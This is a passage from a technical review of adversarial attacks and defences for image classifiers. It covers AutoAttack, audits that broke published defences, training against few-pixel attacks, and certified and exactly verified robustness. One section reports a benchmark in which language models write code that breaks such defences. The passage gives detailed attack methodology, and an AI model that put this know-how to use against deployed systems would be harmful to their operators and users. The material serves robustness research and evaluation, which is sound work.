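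The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the fact that all of them were broken does not give a failure rate for published defences in general. The ICLR audit comes closer to giving one because it included every defence that met fixed criteria. Researchers also have little incentive to publish attacks that fail. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually regard even a successful attack on a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many defences that share a weakness.

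### A standard test

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to give developers a strong test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks, and a classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

- The first is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls. It tries to raise the cost, as the fast gradient sign method does.
- The second takes the same kind of steps towards particular wrong classes, but uses a different measure of success.
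- The third looks for the smallest change that takes the image across the decision boundary.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It recolours random squares and keeps only the changes that help, much as Sparse-RS does with single pixels.

The measure in the second attack divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 4, 3 and 1, this gives (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so this measure prevents the gradient masking that inflated logits caused in distilled networks. Square Attack doesn't use the gradient, so including it guards against masking more generally.

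Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, often by more than 10%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes that many models considered reliable lost a lot of accuracy under this stricter test. Many of these models had adversarial training, so a lower score often meant that the defence improved robustness, but by less than its developers had claimed.

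AutoAttack became the standard test for the RobustBench ranking. It makes results comparable and exposes many weak evaluations, but it is not adaptive because it runs the same four attacks against every defence.

### Defences that adjust to each picture

An ordinary network applies the same fixed weights to every picture. Test-time defences do extra computation on each picture, such as searching for a small change that makes the network's answer more stable. This search makes gradients through the defence hard to compute and attacks slow to run, so standard tests can miss its weaknesses.

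In 2022, Croce, Gowal and others examined nine defences, chosen to represent the main ways of adapting the input or the network at test time. Once the researchers adapted their attacks, none of the defences was significantly more robust than the best fixed defences, and some made the underlying network less robust than it had been alone. Many of the networks kept some robust accuracy, but this came from earlier adversarial training rather than from the substantial extra computation at test time.

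### Defences broken since 2023

By early 2025, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, published AI-Guardian in 2023 with a claimed robustness of 98%. Carlini reduced it to 8% within a few months. The same conference published Sabre in 2024, and Carlini found signs of gradient masking that came from an error in the developers' test code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to zero.

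Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a more unusual defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, they reported about 48%, five points better than the best existing method.

The defence makes copies of a picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, and adds random noise, small shifts and colour changes. The network receives all four copies at once. Its intermediate layers also classify the picture, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers classifying it as a dog. A procedure called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions.

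Suppose three layers give the following scores for a picture of a cat, and an attacker has fooled the third.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 4 | 2 |
| Second layer | 3 | 2 |
| Third layer | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 2.3 | 8 |

A single layer makes the average wrong. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from its other scores and from itself, which leaves cat and dog scores of 0 and −2, 0 and −1, and −20 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which is 0 for both classes here. Finally, it takes each class's median, which is 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is "cat". For the intermediate layers of one network, CrossMax uses a score near the top of each class's ranked scores instead of the median.

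In the example, small changes can affect the winning and losing scores only if they occur in the second layer, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool the first layer. This is probably one reason CrossMax masks gradients.

### Testing the ensemble

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its developers' published code. They first checked whether the attack used in the original test was strong enough, using a method devised by Zimmermann and others. The method modifies the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example within the limit. An attack that fails to find one must be too weak. The original attack found one for only 60% of images.

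They then attacked a copy of the network that averages its layers' predictions, and tested the resulting images on the original network. The table shows the remaining percentage accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
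| The same, averaged over random choices | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. Even plain PGD, run for 500 steps, did better than AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps evened out some of the randomness. None of the techniques was new, and Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence is now mainly a matter of applying known methods thoroughly.

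The evaluation used only 100 images per dataset, so the final figures could be off by about six percentage points either way. That is small compared with the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. The published code also produced a weaker network than the original paper's, which explains why the starting figure was 62% rather than 72%.

### A mistake in the attack

The first version of this evaluation, from November 2024, wrongly reported near-zero robustness. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's result instead of the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 20 × 8/255 = 160/255, enough to obscure a picture with noise.

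The attackers acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. They now save the altered images and use a separate program to check both the limit and the result. Anyone can verify an attack's success by measuring the saved images, which makes success easier to verify than robustness.

Fort maintains that the defence has value. In a preliminary test of a stronger network that combined all 54 layers, he measured robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. If the figure is close to 20%, it is still less than half of the 48% in the original paper.

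He also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the network. If a change of 8/255 alters what people see, the network's new answer is not clearly a mistake. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two altered pictures with a short list of possible classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the network had.

Two pictures and a short list of choices are weak evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their changes resembled the wrong class. They agree that the network's gradients often produce meaningful patterns but deny that this makes the network robust.

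### Language models as attackers

GPT-4, a language model, wrote all the code for Carlini's 2023 attack on AI-Guardian after he explained the attack to it. He still had to find the weakness himself, a step that Tramèr and colleagues had said nobody could automate.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can break a defence on its own. The model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual L-infinity limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

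To find defences, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652, from which they picked 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 simplified defences from a course on testing robustness.

The model works through four tasks in the order a human attacker would follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the first set of tests, and the table shows how many of the 51 real defences it got through at each stage.

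| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and obtain its probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Use the gradient for a single step | 13 |
| Extend this to an attack with many steps | 11 |

Messy code caused many of the failures. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Gradient masking caused other failures. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient unrelated to the defence. When the gradient pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the right correction.

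The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Giving the model the paper describing the defence did not help, and even a paper explaining how to break the defence made no significant difference.

Results improved within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models were almost level on the simplified defences, at 79% and 75%, so performance on these was a poor guide to performance on real code. In total, 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones were broken by at least one of several agents.

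These figures probably understate what language models can do in 2026, because the published results include no models released after the first half of 2025. The benchmark's public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A perfect score may be impossible. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps about four-fifths of its accuracy under attack, so a defence of that quality would count as unbroken however good the attacker was. But halving a defence's accuracy is a weaker standard than the human audits used. Carlini and colleagues also warn that success on their benchmark does not prove that the original defence fails, because some of their versions of the defences may use poor settings or leave parts out.

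## Training and proofs against few-pixel changes

Unlike filters and detectors, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights so that fewer adversarial examples exist. A certificate proves that, for a given image, no adversarial example exists within a set limit on the change. Researchers developed both methods mainly for changes limited by L-infinity or L2 norm. Both are harder when the limit is on the number of pixels, because the attacker can choose from so many sets of pixels.

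### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss on the training images. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. In the form that Madry and others published in 2018, adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst image an attacker could make:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted changes e of loss(x + e, y, θ) ],

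where x is a training image and y its true class. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces.

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 95% to "cat" for a picture of a cat, which is a loss of 0.05. If an attack within the limit cuts the probability to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61. The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. The attack has to run again each time the picture is used in training, because changes that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

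No practical method finds the exact maximum of the loss, so training relies on a search such as projected gradient descent, and the network learns to withstand the changes this search finds. If the search is weak, the training loss can fall almost to zero while other permitted changes still fool the network.

### Why a limit on pixels makes the search harder

Under an L-infinity or L2 limit, the permitted changes form a convex set, which means any mixture of two permitted changes is also permitted. An attack can therefore move gradually from one to the other. The changes permitted under a pixel limit do not form a convex set. If one attack turns pixel A white and another turns pixel B white, the image halfway between them has two altered pixels and breaks a one-pixel limit, so the search has to jump from one pixel to the other.

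*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) describes two leading methods of training against few-pixel attacks, sAT and sTRADES. Both generate their training examples with sparse-PGD, the gradient attack that adjusts a score for each pixel. sAT trains on the altered images, while sTRADES also trains on the originals and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two versions.

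sAT and sTRADES each run sparse-PGD for 20 steps per training image, which takes roughly 20 times as much computation as ordinary training. Cutting the attack to one step saves most of this computation, but on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered pixels it lowered sAT's robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% and sTRADES's from 61.7% to 31.0%.

The fall to zero is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the attack used in training but almost no others. Zhong and colleagues tested three sAT networks trained with one-step attacks. The table shows the networks' accuracy in per cent, with 20 pixels altered in both tests.

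| Pixels altered in training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 70.2 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| 120 | 32.5 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

All three networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the true class to choose its pixels, so the networks had probably learned to predict that class from the altered pixels.

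Catastrophic overfitting also occurs under L-infinity and L2 limits, but there the one-step attack fails because it changes values by the wrong amount. To test whether this was also true under pixel limits, Zhong and colleagues kept the same 20 pixels and applied only part of each colour change. The first network's accuracy never fell below 69%, while sparse-AutoAttack, which chose other pixels, reduced it to zero. The one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels, so existing remedies that correct the size of the change helped little.

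Training with more altered pixels than the test allows makes a poor choice of pixels less likely, but it makes training unstable. The network trained with 120 altered pixels classified only about a third of unaltered images correctly.

### A loss that jumps

The instability has a mathematical explanation. A tiny adjustment to the weights can change which pixels are the worst ones to alter. The loss itself changes smoothly at that point, but its slope can jump, because training suddenly has to deal with a different image. Zhong and colleagues prove that the jump is at most

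c₁ × ‖e₁ − e₂‖ + c₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the worst attacks before and after the adjustment, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the network.

The two attacks can be much further apart under a pixel limit. If each alters 20 pixels and they share none, 120 colour values differ by up to 1, and the Euclidean distance between the attacks can reach √120 ≈ 11. On a CIFAR-10 image, two attacks can be at most 3.5 apart under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and at most 1 apart under an L2 limit of 0.5. Because these distances affect only an upper limit on the jump, they show that training can be much rougher under a pixel limit, but not that it always is.

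To make the loss smoother, Zhong and colleagues replace the label "100% cat" with a softer one that leaves some probability for other classes, and combine it with a loss that balances clean and attacked images, as sTRADES does. They report that this prevents catastrophic overfitting and closes much of the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

### Models trained for other limits

It would take less work to reuse a network already trained against L-infinity changes, if it also withstood few-pixel ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this on nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, along with one sAT and one sTRADES model. The attacks could change 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and its last column counts an image as broken if GRS or any part of sparse-AutoAttack succeeded.

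| Trained against | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | GRS | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity changes (five models) | 8.7–10.0 | 5.8–16.3 | 3.1–8.5 | 2.6–7.4 |
| L2 changes (four models) | 5.8–15.4 | 10.9–18.2 | 6.4–11.8 | 3.9–11.1 |
| Few-pixel changes, sAT | 75.0 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| Few-pixel changes, sTRADES | 80.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

L-infinity training gave some protection. GRS had to change 20 pixels to do about as much damage to these models as it did to an ordinary network by changing five. But the training gave very little protection against 20-pixel changes. L2 training was slightly better overall, perhaps because an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate more of the change in a few values.

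On handwritten digits, L-infinity training even seems to have made networks easier to fool with few-pixel changes. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) lists results by Schott and others for a black-box attack on MNIST networks. The attack had to change a median of nine pixels to fool an ordinary network but only four to fool an L-infinity-trained one. This result comes from one L-infinity-trained model and one attack, so it may not hold for MNIST networks in general.

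The ImageNet results are mixed. With 20 altered pixels, GRS left an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 17.2%, and two L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s with 20.3% and 16.9%. With 50 pixels, the L-infinity-trained networks kept 7.7% and 6.7%, and the ordinary one 3.3%. XCiT, a vision transformer trained against L-infinity changes, did best, keeping 44.6% with 20 pixels and 26.4% with 50. It was also the most resistant of the five L-infinity models on CIFAR-10. Its architecture may help, but the models' training also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and training.

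### Why two attacks disagree by 40 points

Judged by sparse-PGD alone, the sAT model withstands 20-pixel changes on 75.0% of images. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, reduces this to 35.2%.

The sAT and sTRADES models were trained on examples generated by sparse-PGD. The results suggest that this training made them more robust but also masked their gradients.

Just before step 1,000 of a search, the correlation between the effect of adding a pixel, as predicted from the gradient, and its real effect was −0.29 on the sAT model and −0.13 on the sTRADES model. Pixels with promising gradients therefore tended to be worse than average. On these two models, gradient-guided exchanges lowered the loss only 0.6 to 0.9 times as often as random ones, compared with 2.1 to 4.6 times as often on the nine RobustBench models.

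Sparse-PGD's search is easily misdirected because it accepts every new set of pixels. Changing GRS to accept every new set too raised the sTRADES model's apparent robust accuracy from 58.0% to 87.2%.

The preprint leaves open why GRS does better than Sparse-RS by 3.4 percentage points on the sTRADES model, even though every measurement of single changes suggests that the gradient is useless or worse.

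The training did protect the two models, which kept 31.9% and 56.3% accuracy against all the attacks combined, far more than any of the nine models trained for other limits. Zhong and colleagues based their published results on sparse-AutoAttack, which includes Sparse-RS as well as sparse-PGD. A developer who had tested only with the attack used in training would have reported more than twice sAT's true accuracy.

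### A vote over mostly hidden pictures

A certificate, unlike these attack results, also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation gets its certificate by hiding most of the image.

1. Make many copies of the image. In each one, keep m pixels chosen at random and hide the rest.
2. Have a network classify every copy. The network's training images also have most of their pixels hidden.
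3. Give the class with the most votes as the answer.

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel of an image with n pixels. Each copy includes that pixel with probability m/n. Copies without it are unchanged, so their votes stay the same. Even if the votes of all the other copies change, no class's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than m/n.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 75 visible pixels, this share is 75/1,024 ≈ 0.073. If "cat" wins more than 57.3% of the votes, it still has more than half after any one-pixel change, so no other class can overtake it. This holds whatever the new colour is and whatever the attacker knows about the network.

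The network must distinguish hidden pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi give it six numbers for each pixel: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. A black pixel is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), while a hidden pixel is all zeros, which no real colour can produce. An earlier method by Lee and others replaced hidden pixels with random colours, so the network could not distinguish them from real ones. That method's median certificate on ImageNet covered one colour value of one pixel, compared with 16 whole pixels for randomised ablation.

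### Certificates for several pixels

If the attacker changes k pixels, a copy is unaffected only if it hides all of them. The largest possible change in a class's share of the vote is

Δ = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m pixels out of n. The fraction is the share of copies that show none of the altered pixels. The winning class is safe if its share is above 0.5 + Δ.

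| Altered pixels (n = 1,024, m = 75) | Δ | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 57.3% |
| 2 | 0.141 | 64.1% |
| 5 | 0.317 | 81.7% |
| 7 | 0.414 | 91.4% |
| 9 | 0.497 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 0.534 | impossible |

Showing fewer pixels reduces Δ but makes each copy harder to classify. With 75 pixels, the network receives only about 7% of the picture. The table below gives results for four settings. The median certificate is the largest number of altered pixels that at least half of all test images provably withstand, with misclassified images counted as failures.

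| Images | Pixels shown | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

With 150 visible pixels on CIFAR-10, the formula could certify robustness to at most four altered pixels, even when the vote was unanimous. At least half of the test images reached that maximum, so the formula rather than the network limited their certificates.

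The protection makes the classifier less accurate and slower. The 75-pixel version misclassifies about 22% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, three times as many as the ordinary network. Each certificate takes 11,000 runs of the network, 1,000 to identify the winning class and 10,000 to estimate its share. Because the share is estimated from a random sample, each certificate holds with 95% probability. More copies would raise that probability.

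A certificate gives only the minimum resistance of a classifier, and the real resistance may be higher. The black-box attack that fooled an ordinary MNIST network by changing nine pixels had to change a median of 31 against randomised ablation, compared with 22 against the best earlier defence. Levine and Feizi tested this on 275 images and did not try a gradient attack. A stronger attack might therefore need fewer than 31 pixels, but for half the images it will always need more than eight.

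### Getting more from the same votes

The rule that the winner must keep more than half of the votes is stricter than necessary. Suppose "cat" has 60% and "dog", in second place, has 15%. Changing two pixels could reduce "cat" to 45.9% and raise "dog" to 29.1%, so "cat" would still win. Levine and Feizi prove a second condition that covers such cases, but it requires estimates for every class at once, which adds sampling error. They used the simpler rule in their experiments.

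In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) derive a guarantee that is "almost tight", meaning that the vote shares alone could certify hardly any more pixels. They also extend the guarantee from the top prediction to the top few. On ImageNet, the correct class provably stays among the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker may change any five pixels.

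This figure is not directly comparable with the 61.0% in the table, because a list of three answers includes the correct one more often than a single answer is correct. It is useful for services that show several suggestions, but not for a system that has to act on one answer.

### Checking an ordinary network exactly

Randomised ablation certifies a classifier that takes a vote over many copies of an image, each with randomly chosen pixels hidden. An exact verifier instead takes an ordinary network and one image, and either proves that no permitted change alters the network's classification or finds a change that does.

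For one pixel, this requires 1,024 checks on a CIFAR-10 image, one per pixel. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) lists exact one-pixel results for eight small networks, using the first 100 test images for each. The CIFAR-10 network classified 70 images correctly and withstood every possible one-pixel change on 61 of them. On the other nine (13%), changing a single pixel could change the answer. Five MNIST networks each classified 94 to 99 images correctly, and a one-pixel change could alter the answer on one to five of those.

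The 13% is less than half of the roughly 30% that Su and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but their networks were larger and more accurate, and this network had adversarial training. With 70 images, the sampling error is also large.

Each check computes bounds on the values inside the network. Suppose an attacker can set two pixel values, a and b, anywhere between 0 and 1. A unit that computes 2a − b + 1 must then output a value between 0 and 3. A verifier carries such bounds from layer to layer until it has a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, no choice of a and b changes the answer. If it is negative, the network may still be robust, because the bounds become looser with every layer. The verifier then needs a slower, exact method, which uses mixed-integer linear programming to work through the possible on and off states of the network's units.

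### Four pixels and 46 billion sets

The number of checks grows rapidly with the number of pixels the attacker can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and about 46 billion possible sets of four. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which give about 16 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five. At 16 milliseconds per check, eight graphics processors would need about a year to check all the four-pixel sets of a single digit.

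Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, avoids most of this work by checking larger sets of pixels. If a network's classification stays the same however an attacker recolours a set of 34 pixels, it also stays the same when the attacker recolours any four of them. One check of 34 pixels therefore replaces 46,376 checks of four.

Every possible set of four pixels must lie inside at least one of the larger sets. Mathematicians call such a collection of larger sets a covering design. If an image has only seven pixels and the attacker may change two, there are 21 possible pairs, but seven sets of three contain them all: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. Pixels 4 and 5, for instance, are both in 345.

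Finding a small covering is itself difficult. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) found that Calzone's coverings for four pixels were on average about four times as large as a known theoretical minimum. Geometric constructions give much smaller coverings, but only for certain image sizes, which do not include 784 or 1,024 pixels.

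The CoVerD verifier avoids this problem by starting with a covering for a much larger imaginary image and deleting the pixels that are not in the real one. In one run on an MNIST digit, the imaginary image had 292,561 pixels, and the covering had as many sets, each with 12,720 pixels. CoVerD randomly picked 784 pixels to stand for the real ones. Deleting the rest left sets of about 34 pixels on average.

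Larger sets mean fewer checks, but a larger share of them fail. CoVerD could also have used a covering with 137,561 sets of about 41 pixels. In a trial, the verifier proved 94% of random 34-pixel sets safe, but only 66% of 41-pixel sets. CoVerD has to split each set that fails into smaller ones and check those, so it estimated that the covering with more sets would be faster. It completed the proof in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, with 659,326 checks instead of nearly 16 billion.

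On images that withstood the attack, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four-pixel changes and 5.1 times as fast for five-pixel changes. It also proved a few digits safe against six-pixel changes within 42 minutes. In the hardest tests, which allowed five hours per image, it finished 73% of cases.

### Bounds that respect the pixel limit

When CoVerD checks a set of 34 pixels, it allows the attacker to change all 34 at once, although the real limit is four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use a tighter bound that adds up only the k largest effects, where k is the number of pixels the attacker may change. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and depends linearly on five pixels, which can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If all five may change, the margin could fall to −0.4 and the proof fails. If only two may change, the worst case is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the proof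 succeeds.

They also show that no bound of this linear kind could be tighter. A linear bound that holds on a set also holds on its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For few-pixel changes, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the hull exactly. They measure each pixel's change as a share of the distance to the end of its range, so a pixel moved halfway to white counts as 0.5. For a colour pixel, they take the largest of its three shares. An image is in the hull if every value is within its range and the shares add up to at most k.

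Letting values go out of range barely changes the hull's volume when there are many pixels, but it makes the bound much worse. An attacker could then use the whole limit on one pixel and push it beyond white or black. In the example, this would subtract 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 from the margin and leave zero, so the proof would fail.

The new bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest cases, though it cannot replace the covering. Applied to a whole image with a limit of one changed pixel, it proved 94 of the 97 robust digits safe for one simple MNIST network, but none of the 61 robust images for the CIFAR-10 network.

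### FocusBranch

A set in a covering covers an attack only if it contains all of the altered pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its verifier can fix one altered pixel and leave the others free. For example, one case includes every attack that changes pixel 100 and any four others. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 784 such cases cover every five-pixel attack, and each case covers about 15.5 billion five-pixel sets.

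The bound for such a case adds the largest effect that pixel 100 can have to the four largest effects among the other pixels. If the proof fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel and tries again. It can also work with groups of pixels. For instance, it can assume that at least two of the altered pixels lie in a group of 30 and split that group with a covering design. Before starting, it tests a sample of cases and chooses the approach it estimates will be fastest. On one network with a limit of five pixels, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 digits. It verified 49 without groups and 56 without fixing extra pixels one at a time.

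Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a set of greyscale clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10. They left out images for which an attack had already found an adversarial example. Of the remaining cases, FocusBranch verified 99.8% for up to three changed pixels, 98.8% for up to four, 86.6% for up to five and 57% for up to six.

With five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bound and 100 for the original CoVerD. Successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. Every tool had a limit of 30 minutes per image, much less than the five hours in CoVerD's own tests, so the older tools could probably have proved more cases with more time. FocusBranch can also check many cases in one batch, which CoVerD cannot.

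The 740 cases came from 11 networks with 100 images each. The networks therefore provably withstood any five-pixel change on 641 of 1,100 images, or 58%, but all of these were greyscale images of digits or clothes.

There is much less evidence for colour photographs. Deng and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 images on a network with 4,852 units, allowing changes to at most three pixels. They removed the images that the network had misclassified or that an attack had already broken, which left five. FocusBranch verified four of these in about five minutes each. The largest network in the study had 34,688 units. AllConv, one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Su and colleagues attacked in 2017, has more than 86,000 units in its first layer alone.

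## Does stopping one attack leave the cause in place?

Many of the audited defences failed in similar ways, which suggests a general argument against any defence built to stop one kind of attack.

1. The defence removes a trace that the attack leaves in the image, or blocks the attacker's way of searching for a change that works.
2. It leaves the classifier about as sensitive as before to changes in ordinary images.
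3. The attacker may make any change within the limit.
4. Therefore another attack will succeed.

The first premise only describes what these defences do. For example, a median filter removes an isolated dot, and rounding the colour values hides the gradient. The other steps are more open to dispute.

### Where the argument can fail

The second premise may be true of the classifier but not of the whole system. A median filter does not change the network's weights, but an attacker has to fool the filter and the network together. The filter makes most isolated dots harmless, so the two together are less sensitive to one-pixel changes than the network alone. Only an adaptive attack or a proof can show how much sensitivity remains, and developers of one-pixel defences have rarely tried either.

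Some defences that alter the picture do come with a proof, as Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation does.

The third premise holds by definition in a benchmark because it is part of the threat model. But the conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone, because a classifier can be sensitive to a change without giving a wrong answer. In an exact check of a small CIFAR-10 network, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found that most of the correctly classified images stayed correctly classified under every possible one-pixel change. No one-pixel attack can succeed on those images, whatever search method it uses.

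RobustBench lists a similar case under the L-infinity limit of 8/255. One small CIFAR-10 network is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. A better attack within the same limit could therefore lower its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. This guarantee comes with low accuracy, as the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

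A proof of robustness applies only within the limit it was made for, and so does robustness measured by attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit. When they ignored that limit and changed only background pixels, the digits stayed easy to read but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, usually within about six queries.

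The argument therefore works better as a prediction than as a proof. If nobody has ruled out the remaining changes, an attacker who searches through them will probably find some that work.

### An addition that seemed to help

RobustBench contains a small test of the second premise. MeanSparse is an extra step for adversarially trained networks that suppresses small deviations of their internal features from the average. Developers can add it after training, so the same network can be compared with and without it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the CIFAR-100 figures taken from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset.

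| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, published 2024 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, published 2023 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, published 2023 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse appeared to improve all three networks under the standard test. The stronger attack used BPDA to get around the step MeanSparse adds, and all three networks then did slightly worse than they did without it. One of the scores the stronger attack lowered was the 75.28% that Bunzel reports as the ranking's highest.

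The differences are small, and further attacks might also lower the original networks' scores. But most of the robustness clearly came from the adversarial training.

### Which defences the audits chose

In most audits, the attackers picked which defences to test, so these audits cannot show how often published defences fail. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences, from a much larger literature, that three audits had found to be weaker than reported.

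Results on RobustBench are more favourable. Of its 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, 86 keep an accuracy of at least 40% under the strongest known attack, and only five fall below 10%. An ordinary network in the same ranking scores 0.0%.

The ranking does not give a failure rate for attack-specific defences either. Many of the 98 models rely on adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself, so the ranking is better evidence for adversarial training than for filters and detectors.

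### Progress since 2018

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit of 8/255 has risen by almost 30 percentage points. The table lists some of the successive records in RobustBench, with each model's accuracy measured under the best known attack on it.

| Published | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
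| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

An attack can now get 26% of images misclassified, down from 56%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, so developers did not simply trade accuracy for robustness. However, Bunzel found a gap of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points between robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture.

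Progress has slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22.5 points in roughly the three years to March 2021, but by only 7.2 points in the next three. The 2024 network still led the ranking in April 2026. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that every defence lasts only until the next attack. These networks withstood a standard set of attacks and sometimes additional ones, and later networks built on earlier methods. But the progress is mostly specific to the limit used in training, and little of it carried over to few-pixel attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing tool, also reports that testing RobustBench models under several distances exposes failures that testing under one distance misses.

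### How far more computation could go

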